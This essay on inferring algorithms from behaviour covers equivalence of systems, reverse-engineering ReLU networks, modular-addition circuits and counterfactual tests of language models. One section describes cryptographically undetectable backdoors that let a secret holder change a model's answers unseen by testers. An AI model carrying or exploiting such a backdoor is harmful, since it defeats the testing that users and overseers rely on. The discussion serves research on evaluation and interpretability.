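Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. ELIZA fitted the user's sentences into templates without understanding them, but some users were hard to convince it wasn't human. Even if its imitation had been perfect, ELIZA would have been only weakly equivalent to a therapist.

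Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a simpler case, which he takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this calculates

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

Another program calculates the same product but adds (2*n* − *n*) at the end. The two programs give the same output for every number, but they are only weakly equivalent because the second goes through a state in which it holds 2*n*. A third program, which just returns its input, agrees with both on the first five numbers. Flanagan would accept either of the first two as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller wouldn't, because they describe incompatible processes inside the computer.

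Buller's definition of strong equivalence differs slightly from the textbook's. It requires the states of the two programs, and the steps between them, to correspond one to one. Anderson's imitation meets this definition if we count each T\* as one step, because *f* supplies the correspondence. The imitation fails the textbook's definition, which also requires the same basic operations. Anderson accepts this and agrees that the distinction between such theories becomes almost meaningless. So part of this dispute is about how much detail to include when we say which algorithm a system uses.

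Pylyshyn allows three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence.

**Relative processing time.** Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits and then asked whether a given digit had been on it. A person might check the digits one by one and stop at a match, or might always check the whole list. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, lengthening the list from two digits to six adds 160 milliseconds to a "no" answer under either procedure. It also adds 160 milliseconds to a "yes" answer if the person checks the whole list, but only 80 on average if the person stops at the match. Sternberg's results fitted the whole-list procedure.

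**Errors.** People who read a list of words and try to recall it soon afterwards tend to confuse words that sound alike. This suggests that they hold the words in memory as sounds.

**Intermediate states.** These are signs of what a system holds partway through a task, such as a person's spoken account of her steps.

Buller doubts that processing times alone can favour one algorithm over another. He argues that they can do so only if each type of step corresponds to a particular type of brain process, because otherwise we have no reason to expect the procedure with more steps to take longer. He also argues from Sternberg's result that we shouldn't prefer efficient algorithms, since checking the whole list seems wasteful. But according to the textbook, Sternberg proposed a model of memory in which checking the whole list is faster, so the result is weak evidence that the brain is inefficient.

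Two of the three kinds of evidence are difficult to get from an ordinary neural network without looking inside. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for every input of a given length, so it has no useful reaction times. Its outputs also don't include its intermediate states, unless it is a language model that writes out its reasoning, and even then the written steps may not be the ones it used. The third kind, errors, is part of the outputs.

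### What a complete record of outputs would fix

Anderson's argument concerns systems that behave identically in all circumstances. In practice we see only some of a system's behaviour, which makes the problem worse. Edward Moore proved a result about this in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), for machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves the machine to a new state, and each state produces an output.

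Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same results. This is because we can build a copy that counts the symbols it receives and starts to behave differently once the experiment is over.

The copy needs extra states to do the counting, so a limit on the number of states changes the result. Suppose we know that a machine has at most *n* states, and we can restart it at will. If two such machines ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than 2*n* symbols. We can therefore work out how the machine will behave on all inputs by testing every sequence shorter than 2*n* symbols.

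Suppose a bracket network tracks depth correctly up to 50 and then stops counting. If it reads 51 opening brackets followed by 50 closing ones, it counts up to 50, then back to zero, and wrongly answers "yes". On every string of 100 brackets or fewer, it gives the same answers as a perfect depth tracker. A researcher who tested all of those strings would not discover the limit unless she knew something else about the network's capacity.

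If a network takes inputs of a fixed size, a complete record of its inputs and outputs is possible in principle. The network in the task with four shapes has only 81 inputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. And even a complete record cannot distinguish a machine from others with the same outputs.

### Recovering a network's weights

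Some results about neural networks seem to contradict this pessimism. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight segments joined at bends, and with more inputs it is made of flat pieces that meet along boundaries.

Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that these boundaries can reveal the network's architecture and weights. In many cases they could find the boundaries and reconstruct the network just by giving it inputs and reading its numerical outputs. Carlini and colleagues published another method in 2020, which *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) compares with the first. Carlini and colleagues' method assumes that the architecture is known. Rolnick and Kording's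 method takes less computing time but needs many more queries.

We can recover a network's weights only up to certain symmetries. For example, the networks 3 × ReLU(2*x* − 4) and 6 × ReLU(*x* − 2) compute the same function, which is zero until *x* = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. We can find the bend and the slope from the outputs, but not how the network divides the 6 between its two layers. We also can't find the order of the neurons in a layer. Some networks have further symmetries, and for these Rolnick and Kording recover only a large part of the weights. Their method also fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs.

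This doesn't refute Anderson, because it assumes that the system is a ReLU network. A lookup table could store the same answers and have no weights to recover. Once we know the type of system, few imitations are possible, as Pylyshyn would expect. Limiting the number of states has a similar effect on Moore's machines.

However, a researcher who recovers all the weights may still not know the algorithm. Like someone who downloads an open model, she can calculate every activation, but she has to work out whether some of them act as carries or running totals. This is a question for mechanistic interpretability, where it can also be hard to choose between competing explanations.

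### Backdoors that queries cannot find

The weight-recovery results concern networks not designed to deceive the tester. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that lets someone who knows the secret get a different answer by slightly altering an input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the models can tell those with the backdoor from those without it.

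*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such backdoors have been shown to exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers generally assume they do, and the paper describes this as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

Unlike the two depth trackers, which give the same output for every input, the backdoored model and the honest one give different outputs for the altered inputs. A complete record of outputs would separate them, but no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can find an input that reveals the difference.

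A network that has matched a candidate algorithm on every test might therefore still differ from it somewhere that we have no practical way of finding. A mismatch would still count against the candidate. But the theorem concerns a change that someone makes deliberately, so it gives us no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even when given a complete description of the model, weights included. Later researchers extended this to a class of neural networks and language models, but relied on stronger cryptographic tools that are far from practical.

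### Clock and Pizza

In the cases so far, the rival algorithms either give identical outputs or differ only where we cannot observe them. Sometimes two algorithms give the same answers but differ in a measurable detail of their outputs, as in modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around circles, as on a clock face. On a circle where consecutive numbers are an angle *w* apart, *a* sits at the angle *wa*.

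Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that use such a circle. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a similar network, adds the two angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, so 10 + 3 is at 390 degrees. That is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the algorithm can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. This is like identifying a slice of pizza from a point inside it.

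For each possible answer *c*, a network produces a score called a logit, and it chooses the answer with the highest. The two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both logits are highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the cosine they share then equals 1. But the Pizza logit also has a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. This factor is large when *a* and *b* are close together on the circle and small when they are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then near the centre. The table shows the logit of the correct answer on a 12-hour clock face, where *w* is 30 degrees.

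| Sum | Correct answer | *a* − *b* | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For the first three sums, both algorithms give the answer 1, so a researcher who sees only the answers can't distinguish them. A researcher who also sees the logits can, because the Pizza logit changes while the correct answer stays the same. In the last row, the two numbers are exactly opposite and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every possible answer has a Pizza logit of zero, so the Pizza algorithm doesn't determine an answer.

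With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. Clock and Pizza networks therefore both reached 100% accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while a Clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

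They measured the dependence on *a* − *b* with a score called distance irrelevance. They grouped the pairs by the value of *a* − *b*, found the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, averaged these, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A score near 0 means that *a* − *b* explains most of the variation in the logits, and a score near 1 means it explains little. A transformer with attention fixed to weight every position equally scored 0.17, and a standard transformer scored 0.85. An outsider could calculate this score if the network's owner published the logits, because it requires nothing else.

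Zhong and colleagues also isolated one circle at a time and compared how closely each formula fit the logits. For the first network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, 75% might have seemed a reasonable fit for a noisy network.

More than one algorithm can produce the extra factor. Zhong and colleagues prove that if a quantity is a weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles *x* and *y*, and swapping the angles doesn't change it, it must contain the factor cos((*x* − *y*)/2). So any algorithm that begins by adding the two positions in this way will tend to show the pattern, whatever it does next. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat the output pattern as the defining feature of the Pizza algorithm. A network could also produce an Anderson-style imitation by running the Clock algorithm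 and then multiplying its logits by the extra factor. It's hard to see why training would produce this, but the outputs alone don't rule it out.

### One algorithm or two?

Two studies from 2025 argue that Clock and Pizza are not really different algorithms. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), describes them as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. It compares them to versions of a standard procedure for searching a network of connected points, written with different data structures.

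McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. They argue that each circle in a network narrows the possible answers to a group in a similar way, though less sharply, and that the network combines the circles to find the answer.

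On this account, the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found that it did in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They also replaced the first-layer neurons with simple wave functions, and accuracy didn't fall in most of the training setups they tried.

The second study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected from adding the positions of *a* and *b*, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation. The neurons of both networks were most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues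 had treated as the mark of a Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

A third type of network, which received the positions of *a* and *b* side by side instead of added together, did behave differently. Its numbers formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, and its activity hardly depended on *a* − *b*.

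The new results don't contradict the logit measurements. A score of 0.85 allows for some dependence on *a* − *b*, so the published networks may differ only in degree. Whether they run one algorithm or two depends partly on which details count. McCracken and colleagues still describe Clock and Pizza as different circuits at a lower level, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the low-level representations are essentially the same. Both groups, like Zhong and colleagues, could examine all the weights, but doing so didn't settle what to call the algorithm.

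The logits still rule out the pure Clock formula for the network that scored 0.17, because that formula gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair. They are much weaker evidence that the other network uses the Clock algorithm. That network resembles a Clock more than the Pizza network does, but it doesn't use the Clock algorithm either if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right.

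## The view that failures show faulty execution, not a missing algorithm

So far, a wrong answer has counted against a candidate algorithm. On the fourth view, a network may have the ability being tested and still answer wrongly because of a slip, a misread question or an awkward answer format.

### Competence and performance

This view rests on the distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance, which is how she uses it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who can't follow "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked" may know all the grammar but run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, however, doesn't know the language.

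*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to neural networks, using two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But when researchers showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the infants stared longer at the floating objects because they expected objects to fall. They may have dropped their toys only because they had poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the language's grammar.

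In both cases, the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. The infants then succeeded, but Nim still failed, so the same method can provide evidence for or against an ability.

Firestone finds both outcomes among image classifiers. Some networks make the apparent error of confidently labelling a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they tended to agree with the networks more often than chance would predict. Another failure is harder to explain this way. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, but scored at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. Both the networks and people had only two labels to choose from, and Firestone concludes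 that the difference between them is probably deep.

### What can go wrong in a language model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can give right answers without the ability being tested, but seldom consider that it can have the ability and still give wrong answers. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that could cause such failures.

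**Task demands.** Hu and Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format, though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it understands false beliefs.

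A transformer that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation, and often does better if it can write out its reasoning first. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental network that can repeat its internal computation before answering. In one test, a person making lamps buys larger jars because something was too big, and the network has to say whether that was the jars or the glow sticks. It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

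A small transformer that learns modular addition can develop a general method while it still has memorised answers to its training problems. These answers can interfere with its performance on new problems until further training removes them.

Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same ways. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at nested sentences, where a verb has to agree with a subject several clauses earlier. But Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. A few examples are unlikely to have taught the models English grammar, so this is good evidence that the original comparison underestimated them.

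### What a network can do and what it did

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard under ideal conditions. This capacity isn't quite the same as the algorithm that produced a particular set of answers. A student who fails to multiply 47 by 38 in her head but succeeds on paper has shown that she knows long multiplication. But when she tried it in her head, she may have been estimating instead.

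Firestone cites a similar case, in which many image classifiers label a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose texture didn't indicate the right answer, the networks learned to classify by shape. The usual networks could therefore have learned to use shape, but they used texture instead. The same is true of BERT, which failed HANS and then learned to handle subject-object swaps from a few hundred examples.

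So a failure can rule out an algorithm as an explanation of a network's answers under one set of conditions, even if the network could run that algorithm under others. This removes some of the conflict between the first and fourth views. They still conflict over cases where the network was running the candidate algorithm but something else made its answer wrong.

Someone who attributes a failure to faulty execution should say which auxiliary assumption failed. *Just aware enough* (2026) quotes Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". This is reasonable, but someone who can choose the conditions or decide that the model wasn't trying after seeing the results can protect almost any claim.

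### Addition in other bases

Altered tasks are a good test of the fourth view because the researchers who used them often checked at least one auxiliary assumption. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 familiar tasks while trying to keep the reasoning the same. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16.

In base 9, a column carries when its sum reaches nine, and the digit 9 doesn't exist. In base 16, the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen. The sum 47 + 38 therefore has a different answer in each base:

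| Base | Right-hand column: seven plus eight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | one nine and six over: write 6, carry 1 | 86 |
| 10 | one ten and five over: write 5, carry 1 | 85 |
| 11 | one eleven and four over: write 4, carry 1 | 84 |
| 16 | fifteen is the single digit F: no carry | 7F |

Wu and colleagues gave four models 1,000 sums in each base. A model might do badly because it ignored the instruction about the base, so they also ran a comprehension check that asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got right without being told to think step by step, with its comprehension score in brackets.

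| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 (98) | 23 (90) | 100 (100) | 38 (91) | 63 (100) |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 (97) | 7 (77) | 100 (100) | 4 (56) | 18 (96) |
| Claude | 22 (65) | 0 (48) | 100 (100) | 7 (41) | 32 (78) |
| PaLM-2 | 6 (52) | 2 (54) | 99 (100) | 3 (72) | 23 (94) |

These models date from 2023, so we can infer little from their scores about the models of 2026. But the comprehension check helps us interpret the scores. In base 9, GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time but got only 23% of the sums right, so failing to notice the base explains little of the gap. Claude failed the check about half the time in base 9, so its score near zero is harder to interpret.

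The check tested whether the models understood which base to use, not whether they could add in it as easily as in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered sums may be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

However, extra difficulty doesn't explain the differences between the altered bases. Every model in the table did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, and all but Claude still did when told to think step by step. The column method has the same steps in base 8 as in base 9, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in the text that models learn from because programmers often use them.

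A defender of the fourth view could reply that people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar material. Perhaps GPT-4 had one general procedure for addition and ran it less reliably on unfamiliar digits. To give it practice, Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and asked it to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of sums it got right.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
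|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 39 | 98 | 57 | 74 |
| 1 | 97 | 48 | 100 | 26 | 49 |
| 4 | 99 | 80 | 100 | 68 | 71 |
| 16 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 87 | 89 |

Sixteen examples cut GPT-4's error rate in base 9 from 61% to 12%, but Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap doesn't close in bases 9, 11 and 16, and that the gains level off. We can't tell whether the examples helped GPT-4 execute a procedure it already had or taught it one.

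The results do exclude two simple explanations. GPT-4 did not have a single procedure that worked equally reliably in every base. It also was not only looking up memorised base-10 sums, because it could not have scored 82% in base 8 that way. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

Many candidates remain because testing in another base doesn't cleanly separate the column method from memorisation. A child who adds column by column and carries correctly, but has memorised sums such as 7 + 8 = 15, would also do badly in base 9, where such sums are wrong. Her failure would show that her procedure depends on base 10, but it wouldn't show that she lacks a procedure.

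A comprehension check can also be too easy. In another task, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a four-move chess opening was legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops started in each other's places. To check comprehension, they also asked where these pieces started, and GPT-4 always answered correctly. But when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy on the task fell from 88% in ordinary chess to 54% in the altered version, where guessing would score 50%. The check didn't test whether GPT-4 could keep track of the pieces through several moves.

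Altered tasks can also be easier to pass than they look. In a logic task, the researchers changed words in some arguments, such as "dogs" to "headphones", so that the premises were no longer true. A model that had memorised the original argument could change the word back and repeat the old answer. So interpreting success on an altered task also depends on auxiliary assumptions.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

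In a letter-string analogy, a person sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people would change i j k l to i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) argued that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data, so they tested it with an invented alphabet. They argued that if the model was reasoning by analogy, its performance shouldn't depend on the order of the letters.

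Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, made other alphabets out of non-letter symbols, and included the whole alphabet in their prompts. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet changed, especially to symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models all did badly, with people getting 26% right and GPT-4 20%.

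Like Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell checked the models' comprehension by asking which letter or symbol came just before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The models were generally accurate, so they seem to have understood the alphabets.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reject a different auxiliary assumption. They argue that these problems require a model to count to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. In Hodel and West's alphabet, for example, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so changing q a h v to q a h m moves the last letter two places. The letter f is 7th and t is 9th, so k w b f should become k w b t.

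They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people, and much better than it did without code. Since Hodel and West's problems had been published before GPT-4's training data ended, they also tried a new alphabet and got nearly the same result.

Their supplementary results contain more evidence that counting matters. In one type of problem, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on, and it got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed the letters were one place apart and didn't use code to find the distance. It did use code in the problem it got right.

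But the experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. With code, GPT-4 could reason at length before answering, and usually did, whereas without code it had to give only the answer. The prompt and randomness setting also differed, and the researchers scored the long responses by hand and asked again when GPT-4 refused to answer. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, and step-by-step reasoning often helps a model even when there is nothing to count. In the sample response that Webb and colleagues print, GPT-4 used code to construct the final string as well as to count.

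GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, but it still got 50 of the 120 problems wrong, including all 20 that asked it to fix a letter that was out of place. Of the 50 wrong answers, 23 followed another rule that also fitted the example. For instance, x k l y w might become x y l k w, which is in alphabetical order in the invented alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth gives the same result. Such answers made up a similar share of errors for GPT-4 (46%) and people (39%). This is a good reason not to count every wrong answer as evidence that a model can't see analogies.

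Difficulty with counting is a less convincing explanation of Lewis and Mitchell's results with symbols. Their simplest symbol problems only required moving one place forwards or backwards in an alphabet of ten symbols, which the comprehension check suggests the models could do. The models may have failed to notice that the example moved one place, or to apply the same change to a new string, and these steps are much closer to what we mean by reasoning by analogy. Still, finding a symbol's neighbour is easier as a separate question than as part of a larger problem, and Lewis and Mitchell didn't let the models reason step by step.

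Counting explains another of their results poorly. They gave the models patterned grids of digits with one digit missing. In the original problems, the gap is always at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4 or to people. GPT-4 also located the gap correctly in all nine tries, so it seems to have understood the format.

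Even here, one assumption remains untested. When the gap is at the bottom right, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what language models are trained to predict. When the gap is elsewhere, the model has to go back and fill it in. GPT-4 may find the pattern in both cases and have trouble only with filling in the gap. To test this, we could leave the gap in the middle and then repeat the grid up to the gap, so that the answer is again the next item.

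The dispute over letters is partly about what the algorithm includes. If the candidate is "find the relation between the strings and apply it to a new one", counting is an auxiliary skill, and Webb and colleagues are right that a failure to count doesn't refute the candidate. If it also includes a way of finding positions in any alphabet, a model that can find them only in the ordinary alphabet doesn't have the algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf note that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the alphabet while they work. They think this could explain the gap between people and models.

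### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that researchers at Apple published in 2024, turns 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test set into templates, with 50 versions of each that use different names and numbers. Another set of problems adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many pens a shop has might mention that three of them are slightly shorter than the others. A procedure that works out which quantities matter and what to do with them should be able to ignore the added clause. Most of the models did somewhat worse on new names and numbers, and much worse when there was an irrelevant clause.

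Chance could explain the smaller of these effects. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each problem right, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so scores from 84% to 96% would be unremarkable. A spread this wide between versions doesn't show that the names and numbers matter, and a fall of two or three points from the original problems could be chance. Many models' scores fell together, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same problems.

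The comparison tests whether the model can cope with new details, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. A model could follow the right steps for both 7 × 8 and 97 × 86 and still be more likely to make a mistake on the second. Researchers could rule this out by matching the sizes of the numbers or giving the model a calculator.

The effect of the irrelevant clause is too big to be chance. The untested assumption here is about how the model interprets the question. School problems rarely contain information that pupils don't need, so a model may subtract the three short pens because it treats every number as relevant. Adding a warning that some details may be irrelevant would test this, as long as the original problems included the same warning.

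### Matched controls

To settle a dispute like this, we need a control that removes the suspected obstacle without changing what the algorithm has to do. Letting GPT-4 run code removes the need to count, but the code can also do much of the rest of the task. A better control would print each letter's position number beside it, both in the listed alphabet and in the problem. The example above would become q13 a14 h15 v16 → q13 a14 h15 m18. The model would no longer have to count, but it would still have to notice that the last letter moved two places and apply the same change to another string.

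The instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed should be the same with and without the numbers. We should also add the numbers to problems in the ordinary alphabet, to see whether they help on all problems. If counting is the obstacle, the numbers should close most of the gap between the two alphabets, but if the model depends on familiar strings, the gap should remain. A third version with meaningless labels would show whether extra text alone changes the scores.

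We could give the model a table of all the sums of two single digits in base 9, and a matching table for base 10. It would still have to add column by column and carry. If its base-9 accuracy rose to the base-10 level, this would suggest that it had a general procedure for carrying and lacked only the digit facts. If its accuracy stayed low, missing digit facts could not explain the remaining errors.

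Someone could still name another obstacle, such as difficulty reading the table. We could test that separately by asking the model to look up single entries. The researchers who studied Nim couldn't exclude every obstacle either, but each time they removed one and he still failed, it became less likely that he had been able to learn a language all along.

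## Do wrong answers reveal the procedure? Addition in language models

Addition is a good case for inferring a procedure from wrong answers, because we know the column method well and can work out what errors would result if each part failed. The programs that diagnosed children's subtraction bugs relied on the same kind of prediction. As *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) points out, the column method has only two components, adding the digits within a column and passing carries on.

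Language models add under different conditions from schoolchildren. They write an answer from left to right, so they must produce the hundreds digit before the tens and units, even though those columns may carry into it. They also read and write numbers as tokens. Some models use one token per digit, and others use a single token for each number up to 999. A wrong answer could therefore come from the procedure, from the way the model encodes numbers, or from noise in an otherwise sound procedure.

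### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

A model might add numbers by turning each into a magnitude, like the length of a rod, adding the magnitudes, and converting the total back into digits. If it did this slightly inaccurately, its wrong answers would usually be close to the right one. If the right answer were 833, for example, we would expect errors such as 831 and 834.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when it added 20 numbers.

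Noisy addition of magnitudes can't produce this pattern. If the errors followed a wide bell curve, about one in ten would be a multiple of 10, because every tenth number is. A narrower curve would give even fewer. An error of 100 should also be much rarer than an error of 1. A memorised table can't explain the results either, since Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are about 10¹⁴ such sums.

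It is harder to say what the model does instead. Levy and Geva write that it is as if the model misreads one of the digits, but a wrong carry can also change the answer by exactly 10 or 100. For the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they give 823 and 633 as typical wrong answers. The units add up to 23, so a model that carried 1 instead of 2 would answer 823, as would one that read 238 as 228. The answer 633 is more informative because the hundreds digits alone add up to 7, so no missing carry could bring the hundreds digit down to 6. The model must have misread a digit, such as the 3 in 324, or added the hundreds column wrongly.

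Levy and Geva also gave the model two numbers that differed in one digit and asked which was larger. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared magnitudes should have made far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 128. This task involves no addition, so the pattern most likely comes from how the model encodes numbers.

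They then looked for this encoding in the model's activations with probes, small models trained to read a particular quantity from them. Each probe placed the ten possible values of a digit around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Together, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other number bases mostly scored below 20%, and a probe trained to read the whole number from a single circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

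A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Levy and Geva also tested whether changing the digit encoding changes the answer. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circular encoding by 180 degrees, which should add 5 to that digit or subtract 5 from it. Rotating the tens digit, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10% of the time for the tens digit. About half of the answers came close. A similar change to a magnitude encoding succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit encoding therefore affects the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also have other encodings.

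A model that encodes numbers by their digits could add them by the column method or by many cruder methods. To learn how it handles carries, we need to know which sums it gets wrong, because errors in single digits aren't much evidence on their own.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a heuristic that would let a model write sums from left to right. To write a digit, the model adds the digits in that column. It then guesses the incoming carry from the digits in the next column to the right, and ignores everything beyond. If *t* is the sum of the digits in that next column, the guess is either

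⌊*t* / 10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*) / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down and *c* is the largest carry that the next column could itself receive. For two numbers, *c* is 1. If the two values differ, the heuristic picks one at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. They produce a carry of 1 whatever the units are, so the heuristic gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the hundreds digit, which is correct because the answer is 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. Because the heuristic ignores the units, it writes 3 or 4 at random. The answer is 402, so the heuristic gets the hundreds digit right half the time.

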